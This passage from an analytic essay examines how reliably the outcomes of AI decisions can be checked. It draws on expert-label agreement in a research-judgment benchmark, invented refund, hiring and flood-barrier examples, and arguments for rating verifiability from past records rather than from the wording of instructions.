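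Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. To measure the quality of the scores, Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair the researcher hadn't talked to.

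Before the discussions, they matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, which was the case in just 65 of 353 comparisons. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals whose strong-confidence scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

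Random guesses would match half the time, so these figures correspond to κ of about 0.06, 0.36 and 0.54. A lab that used one such expert's opinion as the label would need more cases than with perfect labels: about 17 times as many for ordinary comparisons, 2.8 times as many for the confident ones, and 1.9 times as many for the 92 pairs. These multiples assume that each pair has a right answer and that experts miss it independently.

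On the same assumptions, 77% agreement means that each expert is wrong about 13% of the time. An AI model that always picked the better proposal would match the labels about 87% of the time, and the other 13% would count as mistakes. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because Baig and colleagues often had to build the second opinion from two people's separate scores, which adds noise. An alternative measure gives 83% agreement, though it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Even with a higher ceiling, this test could not show that a model had better judgment than any of the experts.

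No model has come near that ceiling. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the other models' scores were not significantly different from chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Expert labels can't show whether these two models have poor research judgment or reasonable views that ten particular researchers don't share.

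There is some evidence that the models applied a different criterion. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter when they answered the same question. In the same-question cases, the models tended to favor the proposal that answered more directly, although the instructions told both people and models not to focus on that. The models improved by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

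*TasteVal* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring research judgment against the measured results of experiments. On this test, the best model beat the human experts. The two tests cover different research, so they don't contradict each other, but the contrast is a good reason to score judgment against outcomes rather than opinions when outcomes are available.

Expert agreement also depends on how much time an organization gives its experts. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. Transcripts of the discussions partly support the objection. In 17% of the disagreements someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work, so more time would probably help. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well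 a technique would generalize, and experiments might settle those. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More reading time won't remove those disagreements, for the same reason that better criteria couldn't settle how much the hospital should count A's treatment of its workers.

### A refund, a hire and a flood barrier

Suppose an online shop lets an AI system decide on refunds, a mid-sized company lets one decide on job applicants, and a coastal city lets one decide where to build a flood barrier. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

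| | Refund | Hire | Flood barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that resolves | Did the decision follow the refund policy? | After a year, would the manager hire this person again? | After a once-in-a-century flood, do engineers think the site was right? |
| Clean resolutions | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| Agreement among resolvers (κ) | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Cost per resolution | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 1,000 hours |
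| Delay | 2 weeks | 1 year | Up to 50 years |
| Outcomes observed | 95% | 10% | 40% |
| Comparable cases per year | 20,000 | 400 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the number of cases by the share observed, the share cleanly resolved, and κ gives a rough count of how many perfectly labeled outcomes the year's decisions are equivalent to. For the shop, this is 20,000 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.88 ≈ 16,400. The shop needs far fewer to tell a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. It could check about 340 random refunds from each, which takes 57 hours per system.

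The company gets 400 × 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.36 ≈ 12 outcomes a year, so the same comparison would take about 23 years per system, mainly because the company hires only 40 of its 400 applicants and learns nothing about the rest. If two managers assessed each new employee against written criteria and this raised the labels' κ to 0.6, the wait would fall to about 14 years.

The city gets one useful outcome about every 220 years. It builds such a barrier about once a decade, and the chance of at least one once-in-a-century flood in the next 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%. Even if one occurs, nobody will see how the rejected site would have performed. The city can follow Tomašev and colleagues' rule and split the decision into claims that resolve, such as how deep the bedrock is, what construction will cost, and how high ordinary storm tides will rise at the site over the next five years. Those claims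 are worth checking, but a site could pass every check and still be the wrong choice for a once-in-a-century flood.

Reversibility isn't in the table, but it determines how much a bad rating matters. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, it can pay the customer later. The city can't move the barrier, so it probably won't discover a mistake until long after it could have corrected it. It would be reasonable to let the AI system decide refunds on its own but only advise on the barrier's site, even if it were equally accurate at both.

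### Why a single total misleads

If an organization scores each of the six quantities from 0 to 10 and adds up the results, a kind of decision can get a high total even when nobody can check it. Take a bank whose AI system refuses loans. Whether a borrower repays is a clear fact that two clerks would agree on, and looking it up costs almost nothing. The bank makes thousands of these decisions, though it has to wait a few years for the outcomes. It might give 10 points each for clean resolution, agreement, cost and number of cases, and 4 for delay. But refused applicants have no loan to repay, so the share of refusals with an observed outcome scores 0, and the bank can't tell whether its refusals were right. The total is still 44 out of 60, higher than the 42 for a kind of decision that scores 7 on every quantity.

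Multiplying the quantities avoids this mistake, since one zero makes the whole product zero. But the product doesn't show which decisions the outcomes come from or how late they arrive. The company's 12 outcomes a year all come from people it hired, so the company could never learn from them whether the system rejects good applicants. And if the company replaces its AI model every six months, each outcome arrives after the system that made the decision is gone.

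Publishing all six quantities and setting a minimum for each is safer, as in Bara's framework, where low verifiability overrides a good track record. The minimums should depend on the organization's goal. A company that wants to catch individual bad hires needs a short delay, while one that wants to choose between two AI systems needs many comparable cases. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, and a team that wants more autonomy for its AI system has a reason to define its cases so that they just pass, but if all six quantities are published, other people can at least see which one the team is manipulating.

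### Records or instructions

A manager can rate how checkable a kind of decision is by judging how clear its instructions are or by looking up how past cases were resolved. The forecasting evidence favors looking up past cases. Language models that read a market's rules were poor at predicting disputes, but error rates varied widely by topic, and dispute rates varied widely by type of source.

Wording contains some information, but it is easy to misread. Edge-case clauses, for example, went along with more disputes. A manager who took long, careful instructions as a good sign would often be wrong.

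Bara already applies this principle to the AI system's ability. A team can raise its rating of the system on a type of task only on evidence from lower levels of autonomy, and a system that has never done the task starts at the bottom, whatever it can do elsewhere. The verifiability rating has no such rule, and a scenario Bara invents illustrates why it should. A team rates a programming task as highly verifiable, and the code passes its tests, but a human reviewer then notices that it contradicts the specification. After a few such cases, a team that kept a record would stop relying on the tests alone, even though the task description still looked just as clear.

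New kinds of decision have no record to rate them by, and AI systems will make many of them. A short record proves little. Even if all of the first 30 cases resolve cleanly, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. While the new record grows, the organization can also use the record of a similar kind of decision. Suppose similar decisions resolve cleanly 90% of the time, and the organization gives that rate the weight of 10 cases. If 12 of the first 20 new cases resolve cleanly, it estimates the clean-resolution rate at (9 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 70%.

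The shop also has to decide which decisions count as similar. Refunds for canceled weddings will produce far more arguments than refunds for lost parcels, so if the shop puts both in one class, thousands of easy parcel cases will hide the arguments over weddings. If it splits its classes too finely, each will have too few cases to show anything. Records also go out of date, as the Metaculus question did when the chatbot prize it depended on was discontinued. And a kind of decision can have a clean record because nobody looks into it, so the record should come from random checks rather than complaints.

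These are good reasons to treat a record with some suspicion, but they don't make the instructions a better guide. If two people can't agree on what a rule means, the rating should go down, but a rule that everyone finds clear shouldn't raise it until some cases have resolved. An organization following this policy will sometimes delay a new use of AI that would have turned out to be easy to check. The delay would last a few weeks for refunds, but it could be much longer for the city's flood barrier. The city could look at barriers elsewhere, since a hundred of them would together face about one once-in-a-century flood a year if the floods struck independently. But those barriers are on other coasts, and people rather than AI chose most of their sites.
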